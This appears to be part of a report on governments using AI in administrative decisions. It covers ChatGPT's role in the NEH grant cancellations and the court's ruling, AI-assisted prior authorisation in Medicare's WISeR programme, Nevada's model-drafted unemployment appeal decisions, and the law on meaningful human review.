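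The equal protection ruling rests on the keyword list and on ChatGPT's rationales. In hundreds of cases, according to McMahon, the rationale's only reason was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. She compares two discussion series involving veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for one on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, because it would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. It answered no for one in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, with the rationale that "this initiative focuses on veterans".

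Congress had given the power over grants to NEH's chair and none to DOGE. The executive orders did not help the government, because they only told DOGE to advise agency heads and could not have transferred the chair's power anyway.

The plaintiffs had also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. They brought this claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on agency decisions, which is the most obvious basis for objecting that officials let a chatbot judge projects from a few lines of text. In two emergency orders in 2025, however, the Supreme Court had indicated that some challenges of this kind to grant terminations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot set a decision aside. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, acknowledged that these orders seemed to rule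 out its claim in McMahon's court, but preserved the claim for appeal. McMahon did not decide it, because success would not have given the plaintiffs anything more than they had already won.

This limits how far the judgment helps other people. In the invented benefits case, a model labelled the 400 euros from the claimant's sister as income. The claimant has no free speech argument, and the agency that refused her does have power over benefits. Her complaint is that the model got the label wrong and nobody checked. Her case raises the issue of whether an agency can lawfully rely on a model's one-line answer to a legitimate question when the right official signs the decision, which is close to the issue McMahon left open.

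### "There is no distinction to be drawn"

The government tried to distance itself from the model. The passage McMahon quotes from its brief makes the fairly mild claim that Fox "only used ChatGPT" to look at the descriptions, bring out the context and inform the rationales. She took the government to be arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, and that the government therefore had not discriminated.

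McMahon rejected this argument. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", she wrote, and no distinction could be drawn between ChatGPT and the government. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox had called the model's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant where he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and let the project continue. McMahon compared the argument to the excuse of a lawyer who files a brief full of citations made up by an AI system.

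She returned to the point when she considered equal protection. Fox had admitted doing nothing to ensure that the model would not discriminate by race when it applied the term DEI. She held that once the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

The word "adopts" probably doesn't exempt an agency whose staff check the answers and overrule some of them. An official who checks an answer and keeps it has adopted it more deliberately than Fox did, and one who doesn't check is in Fox's position. The ruling makes clear that a public body is responsible for a model's reading when it acts on it, but this is a single trial judge's decision on constitutional claims, and it has no bearing on whether a vendor might also be liable.

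### What a definition would have changed

Badhe and Tiwari describe organisations that paste their whole official policy into a prompt. Fox's prompt had the same form, but it named a policy without stating it. How much would have been different if he had written the policy down?

If the prompt had defined a DEI project as one that "trains staff or selects participants by reference to race or sex" (an invented definition), the plastics history and the Uyghur study would both plainly have fallen outside it. A grantee who saw the definition and the answer could easily have shown the mistake. Fox could have tried the prompt on twenty grants first and noticed that something was wrong, and McDonald would have had a standard to check the rationales against. Instead, McDonald objected based on his own understanding of DEI, Fox disagreed based on his, and the model's answers reflected a third that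 nobody had written down.

Even if the prompt had defined DEI, its other wording would have caused problems. The phrase "at all" set no minimum for how strong the connection to DEI had to be. A whaling museum lost its grant after ChatGPT's output described its planned exhibit as "inclusive", and it might well have lost the grant under a prompt that defined DEI but kept "at all". The prompt also required a yes or no, so the model could not report that a description was too thin to judge. Fox could have allowed a third answer for such cases.

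A better prompt also wouldn't have made up for the missing applications. The model had only a short summary to work from, so even with a careful definition it could have judged only the summary.

More importantly, defining DEI in the prompt would have left most of the legal defects in place. Asked at his deposition how he decided what counted as a minority, Fox answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". He agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an atrocity against Black Americans in the 1870s, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". If he had put that definition in the prompt, the model might have classified the grants more consistently, and the plastics history might have kept its funding. But the government would then have had a written instruction to single out projects about particular races. That instruction would also have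 contradicted the statute, in which Congress told NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE would still have lacked the authority to cancel the grants, however the prompt was worded.

The keyword list bears this out. It was a much more explicit rule than the prompt. It needed no interpretation, would give the same result on every run, and let anyone see why a grant had matched. McMahon treated it as an express classification by protected characteristics, and the government could not explain it away. So a clear rule did help the people it harmed, but only because it was clearly unlawful and they eventually saw it.

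The accuracy of the DEI labels also mattered little to the outcome. The government argued that a class action was unsuitable because the court would have to check the label on each grant. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong, but held that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label marked a grant for termination either way. The plaintiffs could therefore challenge the whole process at once, without needing statistics about the model's error rate.

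That worked because the criterion itself was unlawful. The government's objection would have been much stronger in a benefits case, because an income limit is lawful and people wrongly placed above it have to show that their own label is wrong.

The prompt also did not contain the whole rule. Some grants that nobody had marked as DEI were cancelled anyway, and McMahon certified a separate subclass for their holders. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" on the day they met, and McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate". Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. A scholar in that subclass who obtained the prompt and the model's accurate "No" would not have learned why the grant was cancelled.

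### How the prompt came to light

A US court reviewing an agency's decision usually works from the administrative record, which the agency compiles. NEH's first version contained 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants were selected for cancellation or mentioned keyword searches or AI.

In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. She later cited the census case, *Department of Commerce v New York*, in which courts had also looked beyond an agency's official account. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson. In March 2026, about eleven months after the letters went out, the American Council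 of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) announced that the plaintiffs had filed evidence of the ChatGPT process with the court.

The ruling shows what discovery added to the case. In July 2025, before any of this evidence was available, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) had already issued a preliminary injunction on the free speech claim. But at that stage McMahon thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. They later won that claim on emails and testimony from discovery. They added the equal protection claim only after discovery, and it depended on the keyword list and the model's rationales. Without discovery, the plaintiffs might well have won on free speech alone and never learned that a chatbot was involved.

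The plaintiffs were also lucky that Fox had kept the descriptions and the model's answers together in a spreadsheet, so their lawyers could read what went in and what came out. The opinion does not identify the version of ChatGPT he used, which would matter to anyone rerunning the prompt, but nobody needed to rerun it because the original answers had been preserved. If he had kept only the yes-or-no answers, the rationales that persuaded the judge might have been lost. Other evidence did disappear, because the officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon criticised this but refused to impose sanctions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to obstruct the case.

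Few people who challenge an administrative decision can do what these plaintiffs did. Three national scholarly associations brought one of the two suits, and the Authors Guild, which has more than 14,000 members, joined individual writers in the other. Someone who loses a monthly benefit usually argues from the agency's own file, before a tribunal that doesn't normally question officials under oath. If that file resembles NEH's first 27 documents, the claimant won't know there is a prompt to ask for. An agency could remove much of this disadvantage with little effort by putting the prompt, the text the model received and its answer in every file.

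### The grants after the ruling

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. She specified that the injunction does not require immediate payment or settle whether anyone has a contractual right to the money, and she accepted that grantees might need to sue for it separately in the Court of Federal Claims.

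NEH began to comply within six weeks. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June, confirmed that it was reinstating the awards because of the court order. Under NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions*, grantees must submit a form of assurances to have their awards reinstated, and awards that were still pending or at the offer stage in April 2025 do not qualify.

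The government had 60 days to appeal, and it is unclear whether it did. The wider dispute over grant money continues. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants, but held that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

The order came late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international antiquities trade. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. Her grant was due to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and McMahon ruled a week after it would have ended.

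## Published coverage rules read by contractors' AI: Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare's WISeR programme gives patients protections that the humanities grantees lacked. Its coverage rules are public, a clinician must review every denial, and patients keep their right to appeal. But private companies apply the rules with the help of AI, and they earn money from the requests they refuse.

Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, doctors mostly treat patients first and bill afterwards. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a six-year test of advance approval, or prior authorisation, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), covers 13 services that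 CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including epidural steroid injections, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In 2024, 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of these services, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests.

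### One request, from submission to appeal

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for several years for an epidural injection to treat his back pain. On a trip in February, he unexpectedly learned he now needed approval first, as Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. He went back about a month later for the injection. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

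Suppose Medicare pays for a similar patient's repeat injection only if the last one brought "lasting relief" (an invented criterion, simpler than the real ones). Her doctor's notes say she was "doing better" in January and that the pain was back by March. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as lasting relief.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor can send her request to the company directly or through one of Medicare's regional claims processors. The doctor can also give the injection without sending a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. In that case, the doctor has 45 days to supply the medical records.

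The company first checks the basic details. If the patient's Medicare number is wrong, for example, it dismisses the request without looking at the medical question. Otherwise it compares her records with Medicare's coverage criteria, using its own clinicians and what CMS calls "enhanced technology". The criteria come from statutes, regulations and published national and local coverage determinations, which state when Medicare pays for a given service. CMS also publishes a list of the documents each service requires and tells the companies to apply it uniformly. The doctor can read all these rules before submitting a request.

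Much less is public about the interpretation step. In the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), a set of slides for doctors, Ohio's contractor Innovaccer says it tuned its AI to find specific information in the charts doctors submit. Such a tool could find the imaginary patient's March note but miss the January one.

The company should normally decide within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days. Before the company refuses a request, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm that it does not meet the criteria. A request can also fail because it contains technical errors or too little documentation.

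After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times with new documents, such as a note that the relief lasted ten weeks, and can ask to discuss it with a company clinician who has expertise in the condition. In South Africa, by contrast, the appeal tribunal could not consider anything the applicant had left out of the original form. For a misread chart, resubmission is probably the most useful remedy in WISeR, provided the company answers.

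A formal appeal comes later and is riskier, because the refusal itself can't be appealed. The doctor must first warn the patient in a standard notice that Medicare may not cover the injection, then give the injection and submit a bill. Once the regional processor denies that bill, the denial can be appealed through Medicare's ordinary process. If the appeal fails, the patient may have to pay, so patients who can't take that risk, or whose doctors won't, are unable to appeal.

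### What the denial letter has to contain

CMS gives the companies letter templates or approves ones they write. The denial letter goes to the doctor, with a copy to the patient. It must include a "detailed explanation" of the decision and a tracking number for billing. It must also explain how to resubmit, how to request the discussion with a clinician, and how to go ahead with the treatment and appeal the denied claim.

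None of the items required in the letter concerns AI, so the letter does not have to include the fact that software read the chart, what the software extracted or whether it recommended a refusal.

This omission may not matter much to a single patient. If the letter says that the records show no lasting relief, the doctor can point to the note that does show it, whether a person or the software overlooked it. The omission matters more to a doctor who has received thirty refusals and suspects that the software can't read the clinic's handwritten forms. That doctor can contest each refusal separately but can't check the suspicion.

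The record available on appeal might make a decision easier to contest. The company must keep and share all relevant documentation supporting its decision, and when it reviews a claim after treatment, it must also send the claims processor a log of the medical review. The guide does not specify whether the documentation or the log must include the software's output.

### Requests, refusals and reversals

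CMS has not published full results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained internal status reports through a lawsuit. According to EFF (2026), two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

Approval rates were higher in Texas and Ohio than in Washington. In Texas, 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to early data cited in the National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). Innovaccer's slides show an approval rate of about 80% in Ohio and 45,000 cases since May. The company had dismissed about 22% of those cases and was waiting for records in another 15%, so the 80% must refer only to the requests it had reviewed. The three states' rates aren't directly comparable, because local coverage rules differ and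 the companies may count differently. Still, a doctor in Washington could reasonably wonder whether the same chart would have been approved in Ohio.

Many decisions were late. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes an April survey answered by 16 Washington hospitals. Procedures that the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The three-day limit also appears to cover only the company's decision, not the tracking number that the doctor then needs to bill Medicare. One respondent to a feedback survey about Innovaccer reported waiting more than a month and a half for that number.

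There appear to be no public figures on how many refusals doctors have overturned by resubmitting or appealing. In June, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for data on approvals, appeals and reversals, and CMS promised to reply to them directly, Healthcare Dive reported. Their letter, from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), cites federal inspectors' reports on Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. One report found that 75% of refusals were overturned on appeal, and another found that 95% were for care after a hospital stay. These rates cover only appealed refusals, and doctors probably appeal the ones that look most clearly wrong.

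A closer comparison may be a Medicare programme that reviews home health claims. The first level of appeal overturned 51.6% of that programme's denied claims in 2024, up from 35.4% the year before, according to Home Health Line. CMS said the most common reason was that documents had been missing from the initial review. If WISeR is similar, many of its reversals will reflect incomplete files more than misread ones. But the two can be hard to tell apart, because when software overlooks a page and the doctor sends it again, the page could look like additional documentation.

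### CMS's letters to the contractors

Within three months of the launch, CMS had written to four of the six companies about their performance. Hanson reports on the letters and replies, which became public in October.

| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February: 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; had resolved most causes of the backlog |
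| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February: online portal, due on 5 January, still not working after an extension to 5 February | No written reply released |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February: no decision letters sent to doctors or patients; possibly inadequate handling of complaints | Blamed technical problems and a late, compressed start; clinical review unaffected; meeting deadlines as of 28 February |
| Virtix, Washington | 17 March: blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply released |

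CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. By June, according to Representative Suzan DelBene, CMS had also ordered one from Virtix for missing the three-day limit. Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it hadn't received a corrective action plan. That could be literally true even if CMS ordered one, since the company has to write the plan itself. EFF later also said that CMS had required a plan from Virtix.

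The complaints about letters are the most serious for anyone who wants to challenge a refusal. A doctor in Arizona who received no letter, or one in Washington who received a blank letter, had no explanation to dispute. CMS specifies in detail what the letters must contain, but this didn't help these doctors until the companies complied.

### What the companies earn

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. It starts from the average amount Medicare recently paid for the service in the state. It then reduces that amount by the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, because WISeR did not produce those savings. The company receives 25% of the rest, subject to a quality adjustment. If the average payment is $1,000 and the 2025 denial rate was 10% (both invented figures), a company with a top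 quality score earns:

$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 = $225

| What happens to the request | Company's payment |
|---|---|
| Company approves it | $0 |
| Company refuses it, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | $0 |
| Company refuses it, and the claim succeeds on appeal | $0, with any earlier payment returned |
| Company refuses it, and nobody gets the refusal reversed | $225 |

A company whose refusal is overturned on appeal loses its payment but isn't fined, so it ends up roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request, apart from its processing costs. The rule therefore removes the profit only from mistakes that someone corrects. If a patient abandons the treatment after a wrongful refusal, the company keeps its payment because there is never a claim to appeal. If a doctor tries again after 120 days, that counts as a new request, so the company apparently keeps its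 payment for the original refusal even if the new request succeeds.

The payment terms also don't require the company to recheck other patients' cases when an appeal shows that its software overlooked a type of record. The company loses $225 for the patient whose case was appealed.

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies must process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense and earn at most one payment per patient for a given service. A company therefore wastes money when it issues a refusal that any competent doctor will quickly reverse. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the programme for inaccuracy.

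However, the regular penalty for poor quality is small. CMS combines accuracy and timeliness into one score, and a company in the lowest band loses only 10% of its payments. On the invented figures, a company with 10,000 paid refusals earns $2.25 million at the top score, and in the lowest band it could make up the loss with about 1,100 more paid refusals. The threat of removal probably matters more than the score, but only if the audits find the errors. In June the House Democrats were still asking when CMS would release the results.

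This does not prove that the companies refuse requests in order to earn more, and some of their behaviour suggests otherwise. CMS lets them exempt doctors with high approval rates, normally at least 90%, and a company earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests. Virtix Health set the threshold at 80% in its *July WISeR Updates* (2026), giving up potential income by exempting more doctors. Medicare's regional claims processors are paid under a simpler model, which covers the cost of their reviews whatever the outcome.

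### CMS's defence

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that Medicare's coverage policy has not changed, so the companies only check compliance with rules that doctors already had to follow. It also says that an "appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine" makes any decision to refuse a request. CMS wants software to approve as many requests as possible automatically. It adds that the programme excludes emergency care and that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection.

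Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people makes sense, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone in pain, while a wrongful approval costs Medicare money.

The claim about coverage policy is accurate, but it doesn't show that coverage decisions will stay the same. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, considered the claim in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, had argued that WISeR left the substantive requirements alone. GAO replied that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for these claims to the companies, because the regional processors must follow the companies' findings. New reviewers with new tools and different pay could reach different results under the same criteria. The imaginary patient's chance of approval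 could therefore change even if the words "lasting relief" did not. This is a legal opinion about possible effects, and GAO acknowledged that the actual effect on coverage was unclear.

The clinician's review gives more protection when the clinician reads the whole chart. A clinician who reads only the passages that the software selected probably can't catch a note that it missed. CMS requires the clinician to conduct a medical review of the request but has not published how long these reviews take or how often clinicians overrule the software. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them.

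The number of refusals doesn't rule out careful review. Two companies issued more than 20,000 in about 60 working days, or roughly 330 a day between them. At an assumed fifteen minutes each, reviewing them would take about ten full-time clinicians. Companies of this kind could employ that many, but whether they did isn't public.

### How much was the AI's fault?

Most of the documented failures could have happened without AI. A late portal, unsent letters and missing tracking numbers are ordinary problems of a rushed launch, and CMS announced the programme only six months before it began. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and proposed to approve every request automatically until it was ready. Any early approvals made under this plan are not evidence of how well Innovaccer's AI reads a chart.

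The same caution applies to the action against Virtix. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings concerned the company's operational performance, not the accuracy of its AI tools. CMS's March letter did raise the pattern of Virtix's denials, but that pattern could have arisen because software misread charts, clinicians were too strict, requests were badly documented, or the rules were correctly applied to procedures Medicare should not have been paying for. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare a sample of charts with what the software extracted and what the clinician then decided. EFF's accounts of the released records describe no such comparison and do not trace any particular denial to a misreading by AI.

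The public evidence shows serious delays and some worrying refusal rates, but it doesn't show whether the AI caused wrongful refusals.

### What the records suit uncovered

The humanities grantees learned about the chatbot through discovery. EFF instead requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government documents. It filed the request on 29 January 2026, less than a month after the programme began. EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026) covered contracts, payment terms, audits and any tests of the companies' technology for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations (fabricated statements in a model's output).

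CMS acknowledged the request in February but released nothing, so EFF sued on 25 March. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September and more than 800 further pages on 27 October, announcing the second set in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). According to EFF, the records include the companies' agreements with CMS, the rules for scoring quality, weekly status reports, the warning letters and applications from 66 companies. EFF lists no test results for the AI, although CMS was still producing records in September.

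A suit like this doesn't need a plaintiff who has lost a benefit, and it can expose a statewide problem that no single patient could see. But it is more limited than discovery. EFF could obtain documents but could not question the companies' staff under oath. The prompts and outputs behind each decision are probably on the companies' own systems, and CMS may never have held copies. The released pages also don't reopen refusals, so a patient whose request failed in February still depends on her doctor to resubmit it.

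### The position in Congress

In an opinion issued on 12 May 2026 at the request of four senators, GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. That conclusion allowed Congress to use a special procedure to repeal the rule. In July, Senator Ron Wyden's motion to take up a repeal resolution under that procedure failed by 46 votes to 50, along party lines.

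Opposition in the House crossed party lines. On 9 June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee voted unanimously for an amendment barring the use of federal money for the programme (Olsen 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The spending bill containing the amendment then stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running.

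CMS has kept open the option of adding companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Unlimited resubmissions would be a much weaker protection for such urgent treatment than for a back injection. The stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still cut off the programme's funding before Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

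## A model drafts and an official signs: Nevada's appeals and UK law

A patient whose WISeR request fails can, at some financial risk, reach an appeal that the contractor doesn't control. Nevada, by contrast, plans to use a model in the appeal itself. When someone disputes a ruling on unemployment benefits, Google software would draft the appeal decision, and an official called a referee would check and sign it. The referee can correct a mistake in the earlier ruling, so if the referee checks the draft carelessly, the claimant could lose her best chance of a remedy.

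### From the hearing to the signature

The system belongs to Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). DETR started working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reports that DETR had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in 2024, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic.

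The referee first hears evidence from the claimant and the employer over Zoom. The tool then receives a transcript of the hearing and the case documents. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a retrieval-augmented system, which searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals and passes the results to an existing Google model; DETR did not plan to train its own. The Google model then writes a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, with its analysis.

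According to the journalist Todd Feathers, quoted in Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), a referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it. A referee who disagrees revises it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy. The investigation is presumably about the software rather than the referee, but it still makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

The rules here are ordinary law that anyone can read. The model interprets and applies the law in the same draft. Suppose an employer says that a warehouse worker refused night shifts without a good reason. At the hearing, she explains that she told her manager "I can't do nights" because she looks after her father. The transcript mistakenly reads "I can do nights", so the draft includes a finding that she agreed to the shifts and then refused them. She would lose because of that error even if the rest of the draft were well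 reasoned.

The referee has a fair chance of catching this, having heard her say it. This is a strength of Nevada's design, since the acting chair of NEH had only a spreadsheet of other people's rationales and WISeR's clinicians have only a chart. But the advantage fades with time, as a referee has 30 days to issue a decision and may have heard dozens of other people by then.

### Five minutes, plus the review

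DETR entered the tool for a 2025 award from the association of state chief information officers. The entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reports that the tool had already cut turnaround time by "up to 75%" and "significantly improved" consistency. But Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story of 10 March 2026, reports that DETR was only then rolling out the tool. The agency had been testing it on old appeals, so the award figures are very unlikely to describe live appeals.

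The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours without it. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a draft and its review take 15 to 35 minutes. That saves more than two hours on a three-hour case but makes the simplest cases slower.

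Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports a critic's warning that the tool saves time only if the review is very cursory. That is too strong, because much of the three hours presumably goes on writing, which the tool takes over. But a referee with half an hour can't both reread a large file and replay the hearing. The referee has to skip something, and the draft will influence what seems safe to skip.

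The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. During testing, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems, though teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The project's price had reached $2.6 million. Morris (2024) gave a price of $1 million for the Google contract in *AI could soon help decide whether you get unemployment benefits*.

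*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says that the tool is already in use and that claimants can't opt out. DETR does not appear to have published results from live appeals, so it is unclear how many referees now rely on the tool or how often they change its drafts.

A mistake that the referee doesn't catch may be very hard to correct. Pasquale quotes experts' warning, first reported in Ars Technica, that a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment for the judgment of the appeal referee". If the referee signs a finding that the warehouse worker agreed to work nights, a judge will probably start from that finding. The worker would need the recording to show that it came from a transcription error.

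### Can an official borrow the thinking?

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that an official deciding a contested case must think it through personally, not just catch errors. His main legal support is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations about land that First Nations women held sacred, but the minister relied on a summary instead. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Justice Kiefel added that a "mere summary of them cannot suffice".

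The usual reply is that officials have long signed drafts written by others, as judges do with their clerks' work and ministers with their departments'. In the Dover case, the UK Supreme Court was willing to infer that councillors adopted their officers' reasons. The law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overloaded officials to get decisions of decent quality without using too many resources.

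One of Pasquale's two answers is that a clerk applies legal reasoning with experience of living in the world, while a model predicts the next word and has no experience of how a refusal affects someone. This answer isn't decisive, because a clerk who didn't attend the hearing may know no more about the warehouse worker's life than what is in the transcript.

The other answer is that *Tickner* makes the comparison with clerks irrelevant, because the decision-maker has to engage with what the parties said, not with anyone's summary of it. This answer is stronger, but it counts against human summaries too, and it rests on a statute that required a particular minister to consider particular documents. Pasquale accepts that a minister needn't read all of a 700-page submission, and that a red-light ticket or a fishing licence needs little thought from anyone.

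The practical differences between a clerk and a model may matter more. A clerk can say when she is unsure, and a referee can ask her which documents she skipped and learn over the years where her work is weak. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* warns that a generated summary can turn "genuine uncertainty into confident administrative language" without stating anything false, and that a polished draft looks as if someone has already thought it through. When Nevada's tool missed documents in testing, its drafts may have read as smoothly as complete ones.

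American law offers some support for requiring more than a signature. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked its output. But they are writing about general regulations, not individual benefit cases.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

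In an Australian tax case, a court treated thinking as part of a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and had asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest on it. In December 2014 he received a letter offering to accept a lump sum by 30 January 2015, and its wording suggested that the sum already covered the interest. Primerus, a network of law firms, recounts that an officer had entered information into a "template bulk issue letter", had not read the letter before it went out, and could not explain how the crucial words got there. Pintarich paid $839,115.43 on the last day allowed.

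The tax office then said it was still considering the request, and in May 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the 2014 letter was already a decision in his favour, which left the office no power to make another. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges disagreed. According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, they accepted that the letter looked like a decision, but held that it was not one because the officer had never gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Kerr dissented. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

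This reasoning can help or hurt people when no official has thought about their case. If a referee signs the warehouse worker's draft unread, the worker could argue that nobody has decided her appeal. But Pintarich lost by this reasoning, because it meant that the agency was not bound by its own letter. A claimant could lose a favourable draft in the same way, and one who received a refusal might find that she has no decision to challenge.

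The case probably doesn't apply to most signed drafts. The tax officer had not meant to decide anything about the interest, whereas a referee who signs a ruling means to issue it, even after giving it little thought. The majority was also reassured that a similar data-entry error was unlikely to happen again. That assumption looks less safe when software writes the letters.

### When a signature removes rights

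In the UK, how much thought a human gives a decision also determines which data protection rights the affected person has. The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox calls the change a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

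Article 22A writes the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute. It also defines a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. When a significant decision is solely automated and uses personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

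Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a fully automated decision on disability benefits would need a stronger legal basis. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulations, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide whether a particular kind of sign-off is enough.

The four rights in Article 22C no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the model shaped the outcome. EPIC, a US privacy group, told the UK regulator that this leaves a "massive loophole" in which a human presses a button while the software makes the choices that matter. However, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on local government, points out that many such decisions are still subject to review and transparency duties under other laws, and benefit claimants in the UK normally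 have a separate right of appeal.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tries to narrow the loophole in draft guidance published in March, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
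- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

This review has to happen for every person before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Spot checks don't count, and neither does having designed the system. A Nevada referee would easily meet the conditions on authority and timing. The last condition is harder to meet because it depends on whether the referee went back to the evidence.

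The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on automated recruitment, reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager studied the candidates the software had marked green but only glanced at the red ones before clicking the button to reject them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

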